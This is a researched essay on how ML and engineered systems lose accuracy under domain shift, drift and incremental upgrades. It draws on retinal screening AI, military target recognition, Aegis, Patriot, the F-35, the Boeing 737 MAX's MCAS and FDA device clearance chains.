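Before Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy reached clinics, it found 97% of moderate or worse cases in stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics and found that conditions there affected the system's performance. Many clinics could not darken the room for photography. In the first six months, the system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor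 to grade, and patients whose images it rejected could have to travel to see a specialist.

The rejections were partly a safety feature, because the system gave no grade for images unlike those it could grade reliably. A screening clinic can send the patient to a doctor instead, though this takes extra time and travel. Ariane's inertial unit also shut down when it received a value it could not handle, but a rocket can't wait for another measurement.

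In a later prospective study in Thailand, the system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and correctly cleared 95.4% of other patients. It did better in India, where it found 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the rest. Those figures come from *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which sampled 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients the system screened at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. The system graded the four severe cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral.

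However, India was not a new domain for the system, because Google had trained it on more than 130,000 images from one large collection and on three further sets from Indian hospitals. The accuracy figures also cover only gradable photographs on which three ophthalmologists agreed. The system rejected 20.9% of images, against 13.1% for the ophthalmologists, and about a third of images from patients over 60 were ungradable. Several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company, Verily. The study is good evidence that a model can work at scale in places represented in its training data, but it provides little evidence about other places.

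Developers can also build a system for difficult conditions from the start. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a system trained on handheld photographs that field workers took without eye drops at 20 sites across India. It found 94% of cases that needed referral and cleared 96% of the others. These figures come from the same group of patients that supplied the training images, so they show that a system can learn to work with handheld photographs, but they don't measure how accurate it would be in another country.

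Brant and colleagues warn that a model update can make performance worse, and their table of earlier studies contains a possible example. Researchers tested two of Google's models at two Indian hospitals. The second model was better at detecting retinopathy at both hospitals, but it wrongly flagged more eyes without macular oedema, a swelling that also threatens sight. The share of these eyes that it correctly cleared fell from 90.7% to 85.0% at one hospital and from 92.5% to 88.1% at the other. It also caught more true cases of oedema, so the change was partly a different trade-off between misses and false alarms. A clinic with few specialists might still have regarded the second model as a regression.

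### X-rays, missiles and tanks

In 2022 Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 86 deep learning algorithms for radiological diagnosis that had been tested on images from institutions that didn't supply the training data. On these outside images, 70 of the algorithms (81%) did worse, and the rest held steady or improved. About half of the 86 lost at least 0.05 on a performance scale from 0 to 1, and about a quarter lost at least 0.10. Researchers don't test most algorithms on outside images, and the ones they do test may be more promising than the rest.

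Military image recognition has fewer published results and larger reported losses of accuracy. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser that had learned to find a surface-to-surface missile seen at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it images of several missiles, taken from almost directly overhead by a different sensor. Simpson said it was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its confidence indicated 90%. Anyone who relied on that confidence would have had no warning that its accuracy had dropped.

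Simpson told this as a cautionary story at a conference, and no published test supports it. The recogniser was also far from front-line use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, except possibly in classified programmes. Its AI projects were research, demonstrations, prototypes or upgrades to existing systems. The study also concluded that existing test methods do not translate directly to AI.

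Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images, was already in operational use when Bloomberg reported in 2024 that it correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were right 84% of the time. The Pentagon has kept updating Maven, so these numbers probably don't describe the current system, but they show that an ordinary change in weather can greatly reduce accuracy. Snow changes the background of nearly every image but not the tank, and it can fall where the system is already in use.

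### Models that age in place

An existing version can become unsafe even in its existing domain, because the world around it changes. In 2022, Vela and colleagues trained four common types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data. The models got worse over time in 91% of cases. Some declined gradually, while others held steady for a long time and then failed abruptly, which is more dangerous because earlier good performance gives no warning.

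Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model before and after the COVID-19 pandemic arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% within weeks, although the hospitals had not moved or altered the model. COVID-19 can produce fever, fast breathing and abnormal blood results much as sepsis does. Staff had more than twice as many alerts per patient to deal with during an emergency.

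A model can also change the conditions it works in. If clinicians order antibiotics earlier because of a model's alert, later records no longer show what untreated sepsis looks like. Wong, Currey and colleagues describe this kind of drift as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution.

Drift is not inevitable. Sepsis Watch performed well on patients treated five or six years after those in its training data. The retinal results from India are also reassuring, though Brant and colleagues pooled samples from four and a half years, which would hide a decline in the last year. In a Thai study they list, the share of sight-threatening cases the system found fell from 95.0% at the first screening to 90.1% at the second. That could be drift, or it could be because patients with obvious disease had gone for treatment after the first screening.

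A safety assessor therefore needs evidence that a system is still safe even when its developer has not changed it. A company that leaves its pedestrian detector alone for five years avoids regressions from retraining, but electric scooters and new kinds of vehicle will become common on the streets, and the detector has never learned to recognise people on or beside them.

### Have larger models closed the gap?

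Benchmarks from around 2020 showed large losses in accuracy. WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, countries and camera locations. In one dataset, a model trained to detect tumour tissue in microscope images was right on 93% of new images from the hospitals in its training data, but on only 70% of images from another hospital, where staining and scanning differed.

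The same year, results from OpenAI's CLIP suggested that scale might help. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet, far more than earlier models used. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, lost much of their accuracy on sketches and other unusual pictures of the same objects. CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet, reduced that loss by up to 75%.

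Later work suggests that a significant part of CLIP's apparent robustness came from training on images in the same style as the test images, rather than from an ability to cope with new kinds of images. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated natural photographs from drawings, paintings and similar images in a large internet collection, and trained CLIP models on the photographs alone. These models did much worse on drawings.

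A larger and more varied training set makes fewer conditions new, which improves safety for many uses. In the medical cases, Google's system did well in India after training on Indian images, and the populations in Ohio were within the range of the training data for Duke's model. But users still need to know whether a particular condition was in the data, and the buyer of a large commercial model often can't check. Unusual military sensors and rare road hazards are among the things least likely to appear on the internet.

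In medicine, the accuracy gap remained in 2026. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, which is much smaller than CLIP, still varied widely in accuracy between hospitals after tuning on each hospital's data. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* calls transfer between sites the main obstacle for sepsis models.

### Whether monitoring catches the loss in time

If developers can't predict where a model will fail, they can watch for failures after release. The most reliable way is to compare its answers with the correct ones, but these may be slow or expensive to obtain. For the retinal system in India, the team drew about 400 images at random each quarter and had three ophthalmologists grade every one. Brant and colleagues call this costly but recommend it for all medical AI.

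Even so, a sample of that size gives a weak warning of missed severe cases, which matter most. About 87% of images were gradable and 3.7% of those showed severe disease, so 400 images contain roughly 13 severe cases. Suppose the team investigates whenever the system misses two or more of them. If the system finds 97% of severe cases, as it should, the rule would cause a false alarm in about 6% of quarters. If the detection rate fell to 87%, the rule would detect the drop in only about half of quarters. By the time the team could be fairly sure of the drop, the system might have screened tens of thousands more people.

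A cheaper method checks for changes in the model's inputs or outputs, which doesn't require expert labels. In 2024 Kore and colleagues tested such detectors on chest X-rays, including images from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The detectors registered the arrival of COVID-19 patients even though the model's measured accuracy barely changed, and their sensitivity depended heavily on the number of images available. A hospital can use these detectors to learn that its patients look different, but not whether the model is making more mistakes. The detectors also can't identify a pure concept shift, in which the images stay the same but the right answers change.

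The clearest sign that a pedestrian detector has missed someone is a collision or a near miss, so monitoring can limit how long a fault lasts but can't protect the first people exposed to it. Monitoring is therefore a better safeguard for slow drift in a familiar domain than for a move to night-time use, where the detector's accuracy may already have fallen on the first night.

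## Block upgrades and how each version is tested

Monitoring shows developers where a system fails, but users benefit only once they receive a corrected version. The fourth premise is that field experience with one version improves the next. Armed forces try to ensure this through block upgrades, which are planned packages of changes tested and fielded together as one numbered version. In 2001 the Pentagon made staged development its preferred approach for major weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evolutionary Acquisition and Spiral Development in DOD Programs* (2006). The National Research Council explains that the aim was to find failures early, add technologies only once they were mature, and avoid introducing too many new parts at once.

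### From requirements to the next block

Details differ between programmes, but a block upgrade usually goes through these steps:

1. **Requirements.** Military users decide what the block must do, based on new threats and on problems with the version in service.
2. **Fixed baseline.** Engineers settle the exact hardware, software and list of changes. Later ideas wait for the next block, so that everyone tests the same thing.
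3. **Developmental tests.** Engineers check the parts, and then the whole system, against technical specifications. For Air Force aircraft, the National Academies say, these tests centre on safety of flight.
4. **Regression tests.** Testers repeat tasks that the previous version did correctly.
5. **Operational tests.** Ordinary crews carry out missions in conditions as close as possible to combat. A system that fails goes back to developmental testing.
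6. **Limited fielding.** A few units receive the block first. The Air Force declares "initial operating capability" once a non-test unit can use the system effectively, and full capability can take several more years.
7. **Feedback.** Fault reports and recorded data from those units shape the requirements for the next block.

Regression tests and feedback are the easiest steps to neglect, because neither delivers a capability that anyone asked for.

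### Aegis

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, links radar, computers, displays and missile launchers to defend against aircraft and missiles. Wayne Meyer, the officer who took over the programme in 1970, had worked on fixing the Navy's earlier missiles. According to Defense Media Network, engineers struggled to find the faults in those missiles because everything in them was new. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Aegis BMD* adds that the Navy had tested them too little and tried to achieve too much in each test. Meyer responded with the rule "build a little, test a little, learn a lot".

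The Navy first tested Aegis on land, at a site in Moorestown, New Jersey, nicknamed "the cornfield cruiser". In 1973 it installed a development model on a test ship, USS Norton Sound, about ten years before the first Aegis cruiser entered service.

The Navy calls each major version of Aegis a baseline. Baseline 9 combined defence against aircraft with defence against ballistic missiles, and Baseline 10 works with a new radar. According to NAVSEA, the command responsible for the Navy's ships and their systems, testing still begins with desktop simulations, then moves on to land sites, linked tests across several facilities, and trials at sea. Engineers tell crews about any known defects so that they can work around them, which is much more useful than the warning the Army gave Patriot crews before Dhahran.

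The trials at sea are few. I-Connect007's *U.S. Navy Certifies Latest Capabilities of Aegis Combat System* reports four test events for one version of Baseline 9, in which Aegis intercepted two ballistic missiles and two air targets. A system that failed 53% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all four. The Navy's confidence therefore has to come mostly from simulations, land tests and the parts that engineers kept from earlier baselines. The programme thus depends on the first premise, about past evidence carrying over, as well as the fourth.

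The best-known Aegis disaster shows that field data can help explain a failure, but sometimes only after people have died. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Data recorded on the ship showed that Aegis had correctly tracked the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew believed it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigators recommended letting the large displays show altitude, so that officers would not have to rely on someone else's reading of it. Without the recording, the investigators might have blamed the radar. Years of testing had not revealed how badly a crew could misread the system under pressure.

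New baselines also take a long time to spread. The U.S. Navy reports that it began modernising its cruisers' combat systems in fiscal year 2008, and that seven cruisers had received the Advanced Capability Build 08 upgrade by early fiscal year 2017. Ships in one fleet can therefore run different versions for years, and a lesson learned on one ship may not protect those running a different version.

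Aegis has lasted more than four decades, which suggests that Meyer's approach works. But there is no similar programme without his rule to compare it with, and much of the praise comes from the Navy and its suppliers. Naval writers Holzer and Truver also credit the large capacity for growth that Meyer's team built in from the start, so small steps may have been safe partly because the original design had room for them.

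### Patriot after 2003

After Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Army released software versions called Post-Deployment Builds. Build 6 included changes to how the system classified and identified aircraft, intended to reduce the risk to friendly pilots. The developers therefore used what had happened in the field, but Hawley reported that similar errors recurred in tests.

The Pentagon's operational test office later found in each of the trials of Builds 6, 6.5 and 7 that training had not prepared operators for complex engagements. The problem was worse in the Build 7 trial because the Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators beforehand.

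Three rounds of testing identified the training problem. A software release could change the classification rules, but it could not give crews more practice or keep experienced people in a unit. The fourth premise is most plausible for faults that the next version's developers can correct.

### Using data from fielded versions

The National Research Council's 2006 study of staged development supported the fourth premise in principle and described what it would require. The study recommended that developers use field data to design and test each new stage, that the Pentagon archive test and field results, and that tests of a new version include the version already in service. The Council argued that requirements can be wrong or too narrow, so comparing the two versions directly may show whether the new one is better when a list of passed requirements would not.

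Field data are valuable partly because laboratory tests tend to overstate a system's reliability. The council found that the time to first failure in operational tests is typically only a quarter to a half of that in developmental tests. The study cites an earlier finding that 80% of recent Army systems had failed to reach even half of their required reliability in operational tests.

Some of this gap comes from incentives. A programme that reveals failures early may lose funding to one that seems to have no problems, so managers prefer tests in which their system will do well. Contractors also often treat their test results as proprietary and withhold them from government testers.

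The council wanted testers to work at "the edge of the envelope" instead, meaning situations in which a system can barely succeed. They could then estimate performance in easier conditions by interpolation, which is safer than extrapolating from easy conditions to hard ones. This would also help anyone who later wanted to move the system into a new domain.

The study's main warning was that most later stages would not get a full operational test. Even a full test covers at most a few dozen scenarios, which is very few for a complex weapon. The Peacekeeper nuclear missile could have only 20 test flights. Even 20 flights without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about 14%, so evaluators relied largely on a computer model that they checked against the flights.

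When testers can run only a few trials, they can cover every pair of settings instead of every combination. Ten conditions with three settings each produce 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen trials can include every pair. This method can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, which required a false missile track, a battery in automatic mode and an order to bring the launchers to ready.

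The council was confident that combining old and new data could have a "tremendous payoff", but acknowledged that the military could measure the gains only by trying the methods on real systems. It recommended a pilot study on a few of them.

### The F-35's Block 4

The US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and several allies fly the F-35, a stealth fighter. Its Block 4 upgrade was meant to add weapons, radar improvements and collision-avoidance technology. Many of these additions depend on Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a set of new computers, memory and cockpit displays.

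In 2018 the F-35 programme planned to deliver 66 new capabilities by 2026. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that the programme now expected to deliver only some of them, in 2031 at the earliest. Officials had postponed capabilities that need a better engine and dropped others that no longer met military needs. The estimated cost had risen from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021, and officials had not updated the estimate since.

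DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a review by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, compares three successive versions of the software for older F-35s:

| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software iterations planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Software iterations needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| First developmental test flight | August 2020 | April 2021 | December 2021 |
| Planned release | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
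| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | Not released by the end of September 2025 |
| All planned capabilities included | Yes | No | No |

Version 30R07 was released on time but with less content than planned. In the 2025 fiscal year, operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports were about functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing.

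The F-35's operational tests had consequences, whereas nobody had to act on the faults found in the Patriot tests. In February 2024 the F-35 test team ordered a halt because of critical deficiencies and unstable software, and it did not resume even limited testing until October. The programme fielded no new combat capability in the 2025 fiscal year, though DOT&E blames the delays on poor software development rather than on the testing.

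TR-3 shows that old functions can be difficult to move to new computers even within the same aircraft. DOT&E describes TR-3's first capabilities as a "rehost" of those on the older computers, so pilots were supposed to get much the same functions on new hardware. But the software was too unstable for operational tests. To get a stable version, developers switched off some combat functions that already worked on older jets. By May 2025 the programme had accepted 174 aircraft that could not be used in combat, and the services used them for training.

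Feedback from pilots was also incomplete. When the F-35's mission systems become unstable, a pilot may have to reset them in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The aircraft's maintenance system can't record these resets automatically, and pilots often haven't reported them. A fault that occurs in hundreds of flights may therefore be almost absent from the data developers use for the next version. DOT&E has recommended automatic recording more than once.

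These delays affect whether aircraft are ready to fly. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time US F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38% in the 2021 fiscal year to 25% in 2025. Air Force officials attributed part of the 2025 fall to corrosion, scarce parts and new jets waiting for software, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). Outsiders have since had less information about the upgrade because the Pentagon blocked publication of the 2026 annual report on F-35 production and modernisation, the first time it had done so in two decades, according to Allison's *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (2026).

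The F-35's problems don't show that block upgrades are a bad idea, because Block 4 did close to the opposite of what Meyer's rule recommends. It combined new software, new computers and dozens of new functions while the factory kept building aircraft. The F-22, another American stealth fighter, has had smaller numbered releases, each with its own test plan, and its managers are preparing yearly plans up to Release 10. The detailed test results are classified, so the public can't tell whether those releases have gone better.

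### Testing AI continuously

A block upgrade gives testers a version that stays the same while they test it. Learned models are harder to test because developers may retrain them often, and passing a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in input, and the systems around these components change quickly.

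The guidebook therefore treats testing as a "continuum" that begins before the system is finished and continues after fielding. Testers evaluate the training data as well as the model, and help decide how troops will use the system. Where possible, they add formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what a system can do. The first edition leaves much of the guidance on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to later editions. Less than a year after the first edition appeared, the Pentagon was asking for new commercial models within 30 days of their release.

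For a retrained model, the National Academies want tests under both the old conditions and the newly observed ones. If the pedestrian detector misses someone pushing a bicycle in fog, the company would add that scene to its tests and keep all the earlier ones. The set of regression tests grows with experience, which puts the fourth premise in a form that a company can check. To do the same, the military needs weapons that record what their sensors detected and send back the data. Many commercial tools for this are designed for a fast, constant connection, which units near the front often lack.

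In *Continuous Integration Test and Evaluation Concept of Operations*, Fisher, Jimenez and colleagues (2026) propose to "integrate and test early, small, and often", which is close to Meyer's rule. They would describe even hardware with executable models, so engineers can test combinations of parts before building them. They acknowledge the Pentagon has wanted earlier and more frequent testing for decades, but think digital tools have now made it practical. This approach will work only as well as the models do. Ariane 5's engineers also relied on software models, and missed the fault that destroyed the rocket.

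More frequent releases require more testers, but the Pentagon has cut its central test office, DOT&E. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office had redundant functions, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office has continued to publish criticism, including its findings on the F-35. But it also approves test plans across the military, and with half the staff, it can examine fewer of them closely.

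The F-35 programme carried out only three of the nine cybersecurity tests it had planned for the 2025 fiscal year, mainly because the team that ran them had lost many of its staff.

Newer rules give developers more of the work. A Pentagon instruction in force since September 2026 requires a human to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. Software teams must also record which models and versions they used to write or test code, and military organisations must monitor performance benchmarks once an AI system is in operation. These records would help investigators trace a regression, but they don't replace an operational test, in which people outside the development team find out what happens when ordinary crews use the system.

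### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, waiting for a full test can be riskier than going without one. The American company Skydio sent hundreds of drones there early in the war, but Russian jamming disrupted them, and some flew off course and were lost. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that Skydio had designed the drone in 2019 to meet US military communications standards. The drone was suitable for the domain those standards described, which did not include an army that jammed radio and satellite navigation every day.

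Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, admitted that the company's drone had not been very successful at the front in Ukraine. Skydio used what it learned there to develop a new model that can change radio frequencies when it meets interference. This supports the fourth premise, since the designers learned what to change from the old drone's failures. It is also an example of an unsuccessful domain transfer that led to a new version.

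A single correction does not last long, because the enemy adapts. Georgii Dubynskyi, a Ukrainian deputy minister, told the Journal, "What is flying today won't be able to fly tomorrow." He wanted near-daily updates, while several American executives complained that US restrictions on parts and testing slowed them down. An unchanged weapon can quickly become less effective. Daniel Patt, a defence researcher, told Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% after six weeks of Russian countermeasures.

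At 6%, an update that engineers have barely tested is worth trying if its failures are no more dangerous than the old version's. If a small unarmed drone loses its way, its owner usually loses only the drone. An armed drone that chooses a target after losing its radio link could kill the wrong people. Makers could update the radio daily and the targeting model less often, but only if they can show that a change to one doesn't affect the other.

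### What speed costs in re-evaluation

The effect of frequent releases is easier to calculate for a civilian system. The 200 cars with the pedestrian detector together drive 62,500 hours a month. If the company retrains the detector every month and cannot show that any of its earlier record still applies, each version has only a month of evidence behind it. By the 3/n rule, a month without a serious miss supports an upper limit of only 48 failures per million hours. A version that went two years without a serious miss would support a limit of 2. To reach that limit in a month, the company would need 4,800 cars.

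Each monthly version might be safer than the one before, but the company would have less evidence of this because it would replace each version before building up much of a record. It could partly make up for this by replaying old images, which takes hours rather than months.

Other kinds of evidence take a fixed amount of time to gather. A test for faults that appear after 100 hours of continuous running takes at least 100 hours, and a test in real winter weather can only be run in winter. Crews also need time to learn when they can trust the new version. A company that releases updates faster than it can run these tests must either hold some updates back or let its users be the first to try them in those conditions.

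## When a series of small changes escapes evaluation

A company that makes frequent releases depends heavily on the third premise, that each step is small enough for testers to find its faults. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how that premise can fail. Boeing's engineers extended a flight-control function that safety reviewers already regarded as minor, and two aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

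### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the first MAX in March 2017. The MAX was the 12th model derived from the original, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate, so the rule on changed products did not require it to reassess parts of the aircraft that the changes did not affect.

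The MAX's new engines tended to pitch the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted only when the pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed, according to a presentation from SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute.

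Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where the aircraft also pitched up. Slow air exerts less force on the tail, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and Boeing raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes MCAS in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) as evolving from a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one.

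Indonesian investigators found that the new limit let the stabiliser move much further than the original safety assessment specified (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). Boeing classed an unintended MCAS movement as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to Bellamy (2019), that rating ruled out further analysis of how MCAS might fail.

Boeing's rating of MCAS failures also affected the design. Aviation guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. It allows a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause one. Because Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as major, the system could meet the requirements while relying on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two.

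KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, examines Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise a fault and how much work they could handle. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the pilots in the accident took longer. Because of the lower rating, Boeing also did not test the full 2.5-degree movement in a simulator, or test repeated MCAS activations. If the pilots did not reverse the first full movement, a second would bring the stabiliser's total tilt to 5 degrees, more than eight times the original limit.

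On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta. Investigators found that a replacement angle-of-attack sensor was miscalibrated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). They also blamed the airline's maintenance, its pilots and the company that supplied the sensor. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual revision telling crews how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, and three days later the FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States.

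### Why the reviews missed it

MCAS was a new version that applied an old function in new conditions. The software had gained more authority over the aircraft and acted over a wider range of speeds, so an assessment of the original design could not cover the result. Engineers had exempted Ariane 5's inertial unit from a full test because it had not changed, whereas MCAS had changed but looked like an extension of something familiar.

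Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of the 737's existing speed trim system that would activate only in limited conditions. The FAA therefore concentrated on features it considered riskier, including the larger engines and changes to the landing gear, according to an investigation by the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported by AIN (2020). The FAA's test pilots learned that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, but its safety engineers did not, according to The Columbian. Courthouse News reports that the staff who approved pilot training were also unaware of the change.

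Investigators disagree about how much to blame the rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for changed products, and that this process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how crews would respond. According to HSToday, the inspector general also found that they had followed the established process, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance contributed to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure majority staff, 2020) puts more weight on Boeing management's lack of transparency and on "grossly insufficient oversight".

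Some FAA employees knew about the wider use of MCAS, but nothing in the process ensured that the engineers assessing its safety found out. A rule that reopened the hazard assessment whenever a design value exceeded the one assessed would have caught the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, provided that Boeing reported it. If concealment was the main cause, such a rule would have helped less.

Members of the review panel wanted regulators to assess every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew, and to scrutinize changes with larger effects more closely. But someone must first judge how large the effect is, and Boeing got that judgment wrong when it rated the hazard as mild.

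HSToday reports that when the FAA recertified the MAX in November 2020, it checked the design changes itself instead of delegating the task to Boeing, and required an explanation of how the changes affected the speed trim system. The first two safety issues listed in FAA (2021) are that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that it issued repeated commands. The corrected software compares readings from both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

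### How small losses add up

Small steps can also hide a decline when each one passes its test. Suppose the company with the pedestrian detector accepts a new version if its miss rate is no more than 5% higher than the previous version's, so that 2% may become 2.1%. It allows this margin because chance variation in the tests would otherwise lead it to reject many good versions. If every release uses the full margin, then after 12 releases the miss rate is

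2% × 1.05¹² ≈ 3.6%

The detector now misses 80% more people than version 1, even though every version met the rule. Any single step would be hard to detect in testing. If the company tests each version on a fresh set of 10,000 pedestrian images, two equally good versions will typically differ by about 0.2 percentage points by chance, which is twice the size of the first step. The total decline of 1.6 points is easy to see, but only if someone compares the latest version with version 1.

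In 2021 Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem for medical AI. Drug researchers call it "biocreep", in which a series of drugs, each nearly as good as the last, can end with one much worse than the first. In the study's simulations, accuracy regularly deteriorated under simple approval rules that did not control the rate of bad approvals across the series. Rules that controlled this rate kept bad approvals rare and still accepted most useful changes. The simulations assumed a stable patient population, so the results are less reassuring for a hospital or a city that is changing.

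A fixed baseline needs some upkeep for the same reason. As the streets change, the company can add new images and run version 1 on them too. It can keep the old images to check whether an earlier ability has declined.

### Chains of medical devices

US regulation of medical devices relies heavily on comparison with earlier products. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* counted 950 AI devices authorised up to June 2024, of which 924 (97%) went through this procedure.

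A new device can later become the predicate for another, and the chains can grow long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found that a typical mesh had 33 ancestors spread over about seven generations. AI devices have had less time to build up such chains, but their purposes have already changed along the way. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the ancestry of 98 AI devices that help doctors to read medical images:

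- OsteoDetect, authorised in 2018, looks for bone fractures. It became the predicate for Transpara, which looks for breast cancer. Transpara in turn supported the clearance of eight breast programs and one for prostate cancer.
- BoneView, another fracture program, became the predicate for one that detects a collapsed lung.
- Koios DS for Breast, which examines ultrasound images for breast lesions, became the predicate for EchoGo Pro, which uses ultrasound to detect coronary artery disease.

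A program's accuracy at finding fractures is not evidence that a different model can find tumours. Youssef and colleagues found these mismatches among the 25 devices that help with diagnosis, but reported none among the other 73, which only sort urgent cases or mark possible abnormalities. Reporting none depends on a broad idea of equivalence, because the chain of programs for sorting urgent cases began with one that examines the brain, and fewer than half of the programs in that chain do.

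Other studies also found large differences between devices and their predicates. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, reported that the AI's task changed frequently along chains of radiology devices. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* describes mostly small differences, but it reports that some intensive-care devices had predicates meant for a different condition, part of the body and type of image. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that 50 of the 141 predicates used for AI devices cleared in 2024 were not AI devices, and that 137 had themselves entered the market by comparison with something earlier.

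These chains differ from a series of software versions because each link may be a new model from another company. The regulator's acceptance passes from one link to the next. The FDA also looks at more than the comparison with a predicate. Researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* say that, in their experience, the FDA expects test data from several clinics that did not supply the training data. They suspect that manufacturers do more clinical testing than the public summaries show.

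A good test on patients would give each device a baseline that does not depend on the earlier devices it was derived from, but few devices have had such a test. The title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the count for the most demanding kind, which measures whether patients do better when doctors use the device.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls offer a rough check on whether clearance lets faults through. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with FDA recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k). Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment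 for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a less certain link between validation and recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. In the full statistical model, devices for which this information was missing had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no difference. The clearest association was with hardware, as products that combined software with a physical device had more than four times the recall rate of standalone software.

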